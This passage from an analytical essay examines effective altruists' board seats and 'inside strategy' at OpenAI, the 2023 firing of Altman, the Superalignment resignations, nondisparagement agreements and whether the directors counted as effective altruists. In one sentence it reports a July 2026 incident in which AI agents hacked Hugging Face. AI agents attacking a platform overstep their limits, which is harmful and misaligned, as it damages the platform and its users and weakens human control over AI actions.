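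Karnofsky was not a neutral judge. He has written that he has "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse", and Anthropic had hired him by February 2025, according to Fortune. Critics have faulted how he used his connections after he left the board. When somebody asked him in 2022 about nondisparagement agreements at OpenAI, which stop former employees from criticising the company, he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and hadn't signed one. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that he could have asked his contacts inside the company, or asked the effective altruist on the board to look into it. He may have had reasons not to, but this is one of the few cases where outsiders can see what the relationship might have been used for.

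Open Philanthropy does not seem to have publicly assessed the grant since the crisis. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, came nearest when he told the news site Semafor that its early bets on AI had "aged really well" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The article's example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for developers. Berger did not mention the OpenAI grant, so his remark is weak evidence of what he thinks of it. The Redwood example also has little in common with a board seat. Redwood was examining OpenAI from outside, and Berger said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating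 themselves."

Christiano, the other person Fowler named, has since gained more formal influence over OpenAI than he had in 2017. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He will also attend the company's board meetings, without a vote. In its announcement, the foundation cited his research and his work evaluating AI models for the US government, and mentioned no grant. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

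Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the public no such way to judge its partnership with OpenAI, and outsiders still know almost nothing about what Karnofsky did in his four years on the board.

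## Whether effective altruists should have sought influence inside OpenAI

The grant was part of a years-long effort by effective altruists to make AI companies safer from within, through board seats, jobs and funding. People on the forums call this the "inside game". It included Karnofsky's board seat, then Toner's, and the jobs that people worried about AI took on OpenAI's research teams. After Altman's return, some effective altruists concluded that they had carried out this strategy badly, and others that they should never have tried it.

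The strategy has three main rivals.

| Approach | What its supporters do | What it needs in order to work | What it tends to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside strategy | Take seats and jobs in AI companies, or fund them | Leaders who listen, or enough votes to overrule them | Freedom to criticise, and an appearance of endorsement |
| Public criticism | Publish objections to a company's conduct | An audience whose opinion the company cares about | Goodwill and access |
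| Regulation | Persuade governments to set binding rules | Willing politicians, and something officials can control | Years of effort |
| Protest | Demonstrate, and make working for the company shameful | Public sympathy | Most chances of cooperation |

A movement can try all four at once, but one person usually can't. For example, a director who joined a protest outside the company's offices would probably soon lose their board seat.

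Seeking influence inside OpenAI also looked better in the company's early years than it does now, because the alternatives looked worse. One LessWrong commenter recalled that people then thought regulation would be useless because governments couldn't regulate algorithms. Regulation began to seem workable only when chips started to look like the bottleneck.

### The charge that the movement "played politics"

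On 2 December 2023 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to both forums, commented in Salter's (2023) *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* that EA seemed to have tried to "play politics" with Altman and OpenAI. As examples, Wei Dai wrote that EA had backed Altman with money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good enough reason to trust him. Its members had generally not criticised him or OpenAI in public or, as far as Wei Dai could gather, in private. Toner had apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. The directors had then fired Altman without warning him or giving him a chance to justify himself.

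Some of these examples are stronger than others. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, Altman was co-chair of OpenAI's board and two years away from becoming chief executive, so the grant supported the organisation more than Altman himself. What Karnofsky said to Altman in private is unknown. The complaint about the firing is sound, since WilmerHale found that the directors had not given Altman a chance to respond. Wei Dai also treated EA as a single player, although a funder, two directors and many employees had made these choices separately over six years. Even so, the examples show six years of very little open disagreement, followed by the harshest step a board can take. Another user, chinscratch, made a similar complaint, that effective altruists tended either to "suck up to OpenAI or condemn them" and rarely engaged with the technical details of its safety plans.

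Wei Dai was unsure what lesson to draw. Effective altruists might need to play politics harder and better, or to play less politics and be more principled. They might need to be more principled in general but more skilled at politics when it is unavoidable. Or they might have started from a weak position and done about as well as anyone could expect.

Gwern argued that effective altruists had held a weak position at OpenAI, in a reply that spread well beyond the forum. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited for it, voted for its directors and overseen the creation of its for-profit arm, including the rules that gave the board control. Gwern thought people should ask how effective altruists had ever had the power to fire Altman, rather than how they had let him take over, and answered that "he gave it to them". Gwern thought this also explained why the directors had trusted him for so long.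 He had refused equity and imposed terms on investors that other companies owned by nonprofits, such as Mozilla and Hershey, do without. In Gwern's account, Altman was sincere until OpenAI became enormously valuable, then suffered "giver's remorse" and quietly tried to take the power back.

RyanCarey doubted that Altman had given away so much, writing that Altman had never handed people worried about AI anything near a majority of the board, and that they came close only because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Gwern replied that, by his count, four of the eight directors at the end of 2020 were worried about AI, or five with Sutskever. Linch thought it more likely than not that at least one of the three directors who left in 2023 would have opposed removing Toner.

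Sutskever's 2025 deposition mostly supports RyanCarey. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible because most of the board was friendly with Altman until the departures. A director could fear AI and still side with Altman, so Gwern's count overstates what the worried directors could have done. But the testimony strengthens Gwern's conclusion, because if those directors could act only after several colleagues happened to leave, their position had been weak for most of their time on the board.

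Wei Dai accepted much of Gwern's history but still thought the directors could have done more. Altman might have given the directors power because he did not trust his future self, or because looking careful about safety used to bring more status than it did later. If they had suspected the first reason, they could have discussed it with him early, asked for stronger safeguards, hired experts in corporate politics and got him to say publicly that he wanted someone to restrain him. If they had suspected the second, they could have tried to keep caution prestigious through speeches and articles about OpenAI's commitment to safety. Wei Dai also suggested that effective altruists could have stayed outside OpenAI and criticised it, or made their freedom to criticise it a public condition of their support and then used that freedom often. Another idea was an OpenAI policy encouraging current and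 former staff to criticise the company.

The ideas about Altman's motives would have required the directors to know what he was thinking years in advance. The ideas about criticism would not, and effective altruists had the most bargaining power to insist on them in 2017, when the grant was a large part of OpenAI's budget. Altman might have refused. Gwern believed Altman could have paid the $30 million himself. In that case effective altruists would have lost a board seat but kept their money and their freedom to criticize OpenAI, which doesn't look like a bad outcome now.

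Effective altruists were in a weak position in November 2023, partly because they had said so little before then. Staff and journalists who had never heard a director object to anything had no reason to think the objections were serious. Playing politics harder would have meant competing with Altman at what he did best. Acting on principle alone would not have been enough either, since Toner's one published criticism led him to try to remove her. Of Wei Dai's four lessons, the evidence best supports being open as a rule and more skilled when a fight is unavoidable.

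### The price of a seat

Toner's paper set off a long argument on LessWrong about whether a director may criticise her own organisation in public. One commenter couldn't imagine any board tolerating it. The commenter thought Toner had given up the right to criticise OpenAI outside the board in exchange for her place in one of the few groups that make decisions about AI safety, and that this was a very good trade if she could have kept to it. A director who thinks the public must hear about a problem should resign first.

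Others denied that any such rule exists. Someone from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wrote that Lightcone tolerates and usually encourages criticism by its own members. Another commenter, who was about to join a nonprofit's board, had checked beforehand that public criticism would be acceptable. A third compared directors to legislators, who routinely attack their own legislature's decisions and are not expected to resign. This commenter added that a nonprofit will only stray further from its mission if its critics leave the board whenever it strays.

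Altman acted as if board members were barred from publicly criticising OpenAI, whether or not other boards have such a rule. Open Philanthropy could have foreseen this and raised it. The rule is especially damaging for a researcher like Toner, whose job included judging how far the public can trust what AI companies say. As one commenter pointed out, if a scholar can't write anything critical about an organisation, her favourable remarks about it lose credibility too.

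Effective altruists outside the company also kept quiet, some of them deliberately. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that public criticism of OpenAI would be ineffective, because outsiders did not know its plans or incentives, and risky, because the many community members on its staff would feel that friends were plotting against them and might cut off contact. The commenter expected staff who already had doubts to leave and the rest to listen even less, and recommended private conversations instead. Another participant disagreed, having stopped believing in something like a "benevolent conspiracy" of people who knew which conversations would help. Private conversations were also limited because no private forum spanned the different organisations and kept a record of what people had said.

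Private persuasion may have worked at times, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. After emails between Musk and Altman became public, one LessWrong user gave a more cynical account of the silence. On this view, OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat in exchange for its money and, more importantly, its endorsement, which brought in recruits and headed off denunciation from an influential group. The user thought that once OpenAI was famous, Altman no longer needed the endorsement and moved to take the seat back. The user also estimated a 50% chance that Altman had actively tracked EA as a threat to OpenAI's story about itself.

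Another commenter thought this was naive because it treated Altman as uniquely Machiavellian. A third suggested that Altman had expected Musk to become chief executive and wanted a board that could remove him. Nobody has evidence that settles Altman's motives in 2017, but trading an endorsement for a board seat looks like a poor deal for effective altruists under any of them, because OpenAI could keep the endorsement even after the board member lost a fight and the seat with it.

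### Whether Toner owed more honesty than Altman

Ben Pace had tried to explain the board's silence by how little its members knew one another. In the same discussion, he argued that if Altman used deceptive tactics and Toner answered with the same tactics, people should not judge the two by the same standard. He wrote that Toner had gained a powerful career in substantial part because of her commitment to higher ethical standards, as a member of a movement that prided itself on openness and transparency. In his view, someone who gains a position that way and then becomes "a standard political player" is being disingenuous.

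A commenter questioned how Toner had got her board seat. She had taken it over from Karnofsky, and the commenter did not think OpenAI had appointed him mainly because he was an effective altruist. Pace answered with Karnofsky's own writing, including a 2013 statement that GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, was proud to be part of the movement. Against his own view, Pace also reported that most of the press articles about GiveWell he checked did not mention effective altruism. He ended up making a more modest claim than his original one, guessing that OpenAI had trusted Karnofsky because of his and Dustin Moskovitz's reputations and the money behind them, with respect for the movement as one more factor. EA certainly helped Toner's career, but there is little sign that OpenAI wanted her for her honesty.

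Pace's argument also depends on what the movement had promised. A commitment to doing the most good doesn't rule out keeping secrets, and directors have a duty to keep some. Pace would need to show that Toner deceived people, which is worse than withholding information from them.

It is also unclear why the argument should apply only to Toner. According to Gwern, Altman had built the board so that it could remove him because, in his words, "the board should be able to fire me". He also told the Senate he held no equity in OpenAI. Donors, staff and politicians trusted him partly because of such statements, so if people who gain power by advertising their integrity owe more honesty than others, this applied to Altman as well.

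Pace's argument applies only if Toner used deceptive tactics, and he did not claim to know that she had. The directors did hide their plan from Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and the staff. The main sworn accounts describe this concealment, but none describes Toner telling a colleague something she knew to be false. The closest example might be her apology for the trouble her paper caused, which Wei Dai mentioned, because by Toner's own account the board was already seriously discussing firing Altman when he was trying to push her out. But she could have been sincerely sorry and still have distrusted him.

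Pace's argument is stronger about the movement than about Toner, because a movement that counts the seats its members hold can't easily disown what those members do. A commenter in the thread started by Fermi–Dirac Distribution had objected that lamenting the loss of "EAs" made it sound as if members wanted "some of our own on the inside" rather than sensible people who cared about safety.

### The claim that the strategy failed predictably

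The inside strategy failed a second time in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the departures raised the question of whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually emptying out. An EA Forum user counted seven safety-focused people who had left since the board crisis, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking.

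Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts, which a LessWrong user collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often refused its requests for computing power. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the team's work. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and quit.

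The harshest criticism of the strategy came that same month, in the LessWrong discussion that began when *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* called for the people behind the grant to lose their influence. A commenter offered to defend the view that seeking influence inside AI companies had been "really bad", had failed predictably and had deeply eroded trust in the community's leaders. The commenter, or someone with the same opinion, claimed to have argued this publicly since 2018, predicting that the companies' incentives would defeat the strategy and that conflicts of interest would do harm well beyond it.

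The commenter did not link to any of the old predictions, but offered to find them and was confident that people at the companies would remember them. The prediction about conflicts of interest has held up well, as Karnofsky's family ties to OpenAI and Anthropic show. The prediction about incentives fits the directors' defeat better than their decision to fire Altman. They fired him over honesty, but lost partly because the staff and Microsoft had so much money at stake.

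Another commenter, explaining the erosion of trust, said that many effective altruists had assumed their leaders had "secret good reasons" for supporting the companies and had followed them, in some cases into years of work on making OpenAI's models more powerful. This harmed the people who relied on the advice, whether or not the strategy was a mistake. When leaders can't give their reasons publicly, one visible failure can destroy people's trust in them.

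A defender replied that having tried to influence OpenAI from inside still looked "pretty good", apart from particular decisions where the same people or money could have done more elsewhere. The defender offered to debate the point but gave no argument. Another participant could not see how anyone would get safe AI without some version of the strategy. That seems right up to a point, because whoever builds a powerful system has to apply the safety techniques. But it supports employing good safety researchers much more than it supports a movement lending a company its reputation.

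The same participant also thought the biggest thing to go wrong at OpenAI was "evaporative cooling". The phrase comes from physics, where a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. When the most worried people leave an organisation, those who remain are less worried on the whole, which gives the next worried person more reason to go. OpenAI had been through this before. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a press report that the researchers who went on to found Anthropic had first asked the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed.

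But people left after defeats. The Anthropic group failed to move the board, and Leike's team was short of computing power. Departures probably made later defeats more likely, and the board might have found more allies in 2023 if Anthropic's founders had still been on staff. But departures don't explain the first defeat, so the participant's diagnosis adds to the critics' case about incentives more than it replaces it.

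Readers of the resignation news also disagreed about whether insiders could ever have succeeded. One believed that Superalignment had been "safety-washing" from the start, a show of concern that OpenAI would keep up only while it did not slow the race. Another thought OpenAI contained factions, one of which sincerely wanted the work done, and argued that a company interested only in appearances would have spent its money on lobbying and advertising, not on research that few policymakers had heard of. Things could have gone differently if the board had won. The first reader agreed about the factions but replied that if one can drive out the other whenever it likes, the weaker one hardly matters. Nobody knew that for sure before November 2023, because the board had not yet tried to use its power. The factional account is therefore fairer for judging people who joined OpenAI earlier, and the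 cynical one is a better guide for anyone deciding whether to join later.

### Agreements not to criticise

That month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their equity. OpenAI then said it would stop stripping equity from people who refused. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

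The post's author replied that the issue was whether OpenAI had threatened to take equity, not whether it had done so, and that Kokotajlo had given up all his equity.

The agreements distorted the evidence in the argument about strategy. Insiders who had concluded that they could not influence OpenAI were best placed to warn others, but signing made doing so a breach of contract. Someone weighing a job there in 2022 would have heard mostly from people who were still hopeful. In 2023, Wei Dai complained that those who could best answer the questions were "choosing or committed to not talking".

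They also affected the other side of the debate. The critic in Fowler's discussion suspected that a good opponent would be hard to find, because most people who disagreed were under confidentiality obligations or avoided saying anything bad about AI companies for the sake of their work. That may be unfair to defenders who were just busy with other things, but it means their absence from the threads is weak evidence about the strength of their case.

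Some users wanted to pay the legal costs of anyone who broke an agreement. One EA Forum user replied that the larger danger was damages, which could bankrupt a former employee. The user also thought that an organisation promising support beforehand might be sued for interfering with a contract, and that helping people afterwards would be safer.

### Staying, leaving and open opposition

After the resignations, one EA Forum user asked whether 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, should still recommend jobs at OpenAI. Another thought that if the company had gone badly wrong, it needed more safety-conscious staff. A third replied that the people who quit must have considered this, which made their departure even more alarming.

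The dispute continued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a LessWrong discussion. 80,000 Hours held that its job board did not endorse the organisations on it, and that some safety roles at OpenAI were still potentially very strong. A critic replied that the listing looked like an endorsement to people who trusted 80,000 Hours. The critic saw about zero chance that OpenAI had a role in which any qualified person would advance safety more than capabilities, and thought such a person could at most hope to lend marginal support to a "safety-based coup", which someone had already tried. The critic conceded that a strategically gifted person might still do good there, but argued that such a person would not need a job board to find the place. This last point is persuasive, because the inside strategy seems to depend heavily on who carries it out, and a public listing can't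 select for that.

Others thought the defeat might free the movement to oppose AI companies openly. *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, a post written after the firing failed, described advocates' approach to AI companies, including its author's own, as almost exclusively friendly, especially toward OpenAI. It argued that cooperation should remain the priority but that advocates might also adopt the ordinary tools of political advocacy that other civil society groups use. A supporter went further, arguing that effective altruists had diluted their warnings about extinction by being too eager to take jobs at the companies and too wary of upsetting their leaders, and that they should stop playing nice now that OpenAI had.

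A commenter named Manuel feared that a "full-drawn war mode" against Altman would lead him and the rest of the industry to cut off everyone associated with EA or the rationalists, bringing about the outcome the campaigners feared. Another reader recommended starting with easier fights and noted that some proposals for gentle pushback were rather aggressive. The best argument for opposition came from someone who thought the directors had been outplayed in a setting that favoured their opponents, because Microsoft wanted profits and the employees wanted careers. Politicians have different incentives, and the public was moving towards regulation. If so, the movement had picked the wrong place to fight, and being shut out of it was less of a loss than it seemed.

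### Whether the lesson carries over to Anthropic

Once OpenAI looked lost, some effective altruists proposed sending talented people to Anthropic so that a safer company would win the AI race. When one user suggested this on the EA Forum, another replied, "That sounds like the way OpenAI got started." The first user answered that a company in the lead has less reason to cut corners, and that its leaders' beliefs mattered most. This user thought Altman had probably never cared much about safety, but Dario and Daniela Amodei did. A sceptic doubted that leaders' beliefs would still matter most as AI companies grew massive and needed vast investment.

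The people most worried about AI founded Anthropic and run it, whereas at OpenAI they were directors and researchers who tried to influence a chief executive and lost. Anthropic's founders also made it a public benefit corporation and avoided OpenAI's arrangement of a nonprofit controlling a company, which Gwern thought they had come to regard as a terrible idea. So the lessons about boardroom politics don't transfer easily to Anthropic. But if its founders start to give in to commercial pressure, worried employees will face the same choice that Leike faced, and trusting the leaders' beliefs will not help them make it.

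Commercial pressure has grown across AI companies. Hilton, who researched reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" while the commercial side was starting up, and that staying insulated now was "probably somewhat different". His experience is evidence against the claim that seeking influence inside OpenAI was hopeless from the start, since a researcher could do work with no commercial purpose for years. But his remark about conditions now is a reason to doubt that a researcher joining Anthropic today would get the same freedom.

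The critics see the same pattern recurring with Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter believed that many capable researchers who cared about safety had joined whichever company had "the most safetywashed brand", which used to be OpenAI and was now Anthropic. Another blamed Open Philanthropy for steering talent towards testing models and drafting companies' own safety policies because it was biased towards trusting the companies, and expected people to regard this as a mistake within a few years. A critic in Fowler's discussion said that people avoided implying anything bad about Anthropic, which, if true, repeats the earlier silence about OpenAI. Karnofsky, one of the people best placed to compare the two companies, now works at Anthropic and so has a personal stake in the comparison.

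None of this shows that Anthropic will end up like OpenAI. The participant who blamed evaporative cooling felt fine about Anthropic so long as it showed no signs of losing its most worried people. That is a usable test only if people can leave a company and explain why, and OpenAI's agreements hid the reasons for departures for years.

Others want insiders to warn openly of AI's dangers while they still have their jobs. In a LessWrong exchange about this, one commenter thought that even twelve respected people inside a single company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Another doubted that a handful would sway anyone outside when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, was already giving the same warning and the companies' chief executives were not. Both agreed it would be hard to find more than fifty people willing to speak out.

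## Whether the directors counted as effective altruists

People who blame effective altruism for what happened at OpenAI assume that Toner and McCauley belonged to it. But shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists," according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*.

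After Altman was removed, the press described the directors very differently. Gizmodo wrote that most of them shared ties to effective altruism. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune (2023) reported more cautiously that "at least two" of the directors had ties to the movement.

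The movement has no membership list, so all of these writers relied on some rough test. The four common tests are whether a person calls themselves an effective altruist, has worked for the movement's organisations or taken its money, sits on those organisations' boards, or shares the movement's views. For most of the people who mattered in November 2023, the result depends on which test is used.

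### Four tests and five people

Self-description is a poor test of whether Toner was an effective altruist. Her widely cited 2014 EA Forum post, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, advised readers to avoid calling themselves effective altruists. She wrote that effective altruism, unlike feminism and secularism, asks a question instead of answering one: how can I do the most good with the resources I have? It therefore has no fixed set of beliefs for members to accept. She also argued that people who say "I am an effective altruist" mean that they think the movement is important, but listeners hear a boast that their altruism works.

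Toner suggested "aspiring effective altruist" or "member of the Effective Altruism movement" instead of "effective altruist". Anyone who took this advice could truthfully tell a reporter that they didn't call themselves an effective altruist while being as involved in the movement as ever. Toner was clearly involved herself at the time, since her heading for the advice was about what "we" should call "ourselves".

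McCauley does not seem to have said publicly whether she was an effective altruist. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to count the board's effective altruists in late November 2023, in a passage reproduced on the archive page *Tasha McCauley*. He wrote that D'Angelo had "never explicitly identified" with the movement or with the people worried about AI risk. Summers, however, said that he "believe[s] in effective altruism". He had said something similar in 2017, possibly in *Larry Summers on Macroeconomics, Mentorship, and Avoiding Complacency*, a Conversations with Tyler interview that touched on philanthropy. Counting only directors who described themselves as effective altruists would therefore include Summers, whom hardly anyone had in mind, and make Toner a doubtful case.

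Toner had much clearer ties to effective altruism through jobs and funding. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her employer in 2023 had started with its money. The evidence on McCauley is thinner. Alexander did not know how she had got her seat on OpenAI's board. He later called her husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a long-time effective altruist, but that is weak evidence of her own views. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook from 2004 to 2008 and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. That connects him to the movement's biggest donor, but not to any of its organisations.

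The best evidence that McCauley counted as an effective altruist is that she was a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. In the thread that Fermi–Dirac Distribution started, one user called both women "senior EAs" and wrote that both sat on the boards of important EA organisations, but admitted to knowing almost nothing about McCauley's work, her position on AI safety or what she thought of effective altruism. The user could reasonably call her senior without knowing her views, because a trustee has power over the movement's institutions whatever she privately believes.

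Shared views are the hardest test to apply, because the result depends on which views count. The Daily Beast treated the fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity as a key tenet of effective altruism, and on that basis linked all four directors who had fired Altman to the movement. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected to this kind of reasoning in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an essay in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines, and that nobody would call them sympathetic to the movement for that reason.

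In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including D'Angelo, Sutskever, Murati and Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If signing it made D'Angelo an effective altruist, it would make Altman one too.

D'Angelo's other public remarks don't suggest much alarm about AI. In the three months before the firing, he posted that living through the creation of artificial general intelligence was "so incredible" and recommended an article on the unintended consequences of pausing AI research. A LessWrong reader who knew his posts was surprised to find him on the board. Sutskever was plainly worried about AI, since he led the Superalignment team, but worrying about it was also his job. Summers was hardly a "tech doomer", in the words of Fortune (2023).

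By Toner's account, fear of AI could not define membership in the movement, because its favoured causes are its best guesses and not its core ideas. A commenter on her post proposed defining the movement by its method, which is to care about everyone more or less equally, compare all the options with an open mind, stay humble about one's conclusions, use evidence and reason, and then act on the result. Toner agreed that she should have included these points. They would make a good test of the directors' views, but nobody seems to have asked D'Angelo or Sutskever about any of them.

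| | Calls themselves one | Worked for or took money from the movement | Sat on its boards | Shared its views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Advised against the label, as an insider | Yes, at Open Philanthropy and then CSET | Yes, according to a forum user | Yes |
| McCauley | No known statement | Unclear | Yes, at Effective Ventures | Probably |
| D'Angelo | No | No, though he knew its main donor | No | Signed the extinction statement, but doubted a pause |
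| Sutskever | No known statement | No sign of it | No sign of it | On AI risk, yes; otherwise unknown |
| Summers | Said he believed in it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Not on AI risk, apparently |

The news site Semafor had nevertheless credited D'Angelo with "deep ties" to the movement. Lovely found that its evidence consisted of D'Angelo's connections to Facebook and Asana and an assertion, made without supporting links, that he had echoed the movement's concerns about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one. Lovely also reported that Toner's name appeared 87 times on the EA Forum and McCauley's 24 times, while D'Angelo's had never appeared. The count for D'Angelo must be from before the crisis, because a user in Larks's thread described his career at Facebook as people tried to make sense of the firing. Mentions are a crude measure of ties,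 since people also mention those they distrust, but someone never discussed on the forum is unlikely to have had deep ties to its users.

Alexander was not sure how to count D'Angelo, because he "seems to have sided with the EAs in the recent fight". Voting with the EAs is a poor test of being one, since Sutskever voted with them on Thursday but had turned against them by Monday.

### Karnofsky's affiliation and his seat

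Toner had taken over Karnofsky's seat. A LessWrong commenter who disagreed with Ben Pace argued that if OpenAI did not choose Karnofsky mainly for his ties to effective altruism, the movement's name had little to do with either appointment.

Pace replied with quotations from 2013 to 2017 that went well beyond the early post about GiveWell. In 2015, Karnofsky called GiveWell "an effective altruist organization" on the EA Forum, though he added that some interpretations of the term did not apply. In April 2016 he named two colleagues, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who would work with him on AI risk. Pace recalled that both had come from research organisations close to the movement. Later that year Karnofsky argued that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to work on AI risk, partly because of its connections to the effective altruism community, which included many of the people who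 had done most to raise the subject. Pace's last item was the 2017 grant itself.

These quotations show that Karnofsky ran an organisation that considered itself part of the movement, and that the movement had helped turn it towards AI. This explains why Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat. But the commenter had asked why OpenAI gave it one, and the quotations contain little evidence about that, so Pace had to guess.

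The affiliation may have mattered more than the commenter allowed. Critics of the grant have long complained that it gave OpenAI moral legitimacy among effective altruists. A funder with no standing among them could not have done that. If the critics are right, Karnofsky's affiliation was part of what made him useful to OpenAI, whether or not Altman thought of it that way in 2017.

Pace concluded that "an EA organization got a board seat at OpenAI" was an accurate description, and his evidence supports that. His further claim, that the directors' actions reflect directly on the movement, needs more support than Karnofsky's old blog posts, because it depends on how Toner and McCauley were chosen. When OpenAI announced Toner's appointment in 2021, it cited her expertise in AI policy, and Greg Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". Both treated her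 as a specialist, although the movement had done a lot to fund her field. Pace also assumed that Karnofsky had picked McCauley. Karnofsky was on the board when she joined in 2018, so he presumably had a say, but nobody has produced evidence that she was his candidate.

### The argument over a thread title

Fermi–Dirac Distribution originally titled a thread about Altman's return with the claim that the EAs were out of the board. The first reader to object asked people not to phrase things in such a "tribal" way. The reader wrote that nobody knew what had happened, and that the title put the directors' identity at the centre of it.

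The user who called both women senior EAs answered that the title was literally accurate, since there had been two effective altruists on the board and they were gone. Another reader wrote that Summers had agreed with at least some of the movement's arguments, so the title was accurate only if it meant people who explicitly identify with the community, "which seems tribal". This reader preferred just to name the two women. The defender judged by standing in the movement's organisations, while the critic considered shared views and self-identification.

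Fermi–Dirac Distribution changed the title because of Summers, then noticed that readers seemed to disagree with the reason. The readers were right, because one approving remark from 2017 doesn't put an economist in the same position as a trustee of Effective Ventures. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that Summers left the board in November 2025 as he withdrew from public roles over his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. If his remark had made him an effective altruist, his departure would have counted as the movement's loss of another director.

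A better objection to the title, unrelated to Summers, came from a reader who asked its defender to think about "what does it mean for us to be concerned" that effective altruists had left the board. The reader argued that if people wanted a director who would resist the pressure for profit, it did not matter whether that person was an effective altruist. The defender replied that the title did not imply otherwise, but the two did not find a short replacement they both liked. The reader who thought of "Safety is out" rejected it because it still suggested that the movement had a monopoly on safety.

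Another user pointed out that people at OpenAI had reportedly used much the same phrase. According to press reports, Sutskever had heard shortly before the firing that the aim was to remove effective altruists from the board, starting with Toner, partly so that the media would not portray the company's leaders as "a bunch of effective altruists". The user was unsure whether this made the title better or worse.

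The report rests on anonymous sources, and sworn testimony supports only part of it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms that he and Altman discussed removing Toner, but the discussion followed her paper, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. He had only "vague knowledge" that she had been associated with Open Philanthropy. OpenAI did have a reason to avoid being associated with effective altruism that autumn. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and the movement's best-known adherent, had been convicted of fraud weeks before the firing. If the reports are right, some of OpenAI's leaders were trying to remove a director for being an effective altruist at about the time its spokesman was telling a reporter that it had no such directors.

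In that deposition, taken in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether she and her brother were at Anthropic. The lawyer never mentioned effective altruism and was presumably hinting at a conflict of interest. But the questions began with Toner's job at Open Philanthropy, which OpenAI's denial in 2023 had not mentioned.

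### Ways of keeping a distance

Effective altruists rarely denied that Toner and McCauley belonged to the movement. OpenAI flatly denied that they did, and Lovely, who thought that blaming the movement was a stretch, called this a "bullshit claim" because the two women's ties to effective altruism were so deep. Alexander took their membership for granted when he wrote that D'Angelo had sided with "the EAs". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to groups linked to the movement, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile "EA-motivated governance schemes" were, applying the label to the whole arrangement. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, said in DailyAI that the board had power on paper but that much of it lay in practice with Altman, the employees and Microsoft.

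None of the movement's organisations seems to have publicly disowned the two directors. Doing so would have been awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because McCauley was a trustee of the charity that housed it.

Effective altruists did deny that D'Angelo was one of them, and they were correct. An EA Forum reader made the same complaint about Semafor's article as Lovely did.

More often, people denied that the directors spoke for the movement. The user who objected to the line "we at least were the good guys" did so partly because effective altruists had no consensus about the firing. The commenter who wrote the line replied that "we" referred more to people concerned about AI safety than to effective altruists. That larger group also includes Sutskever.

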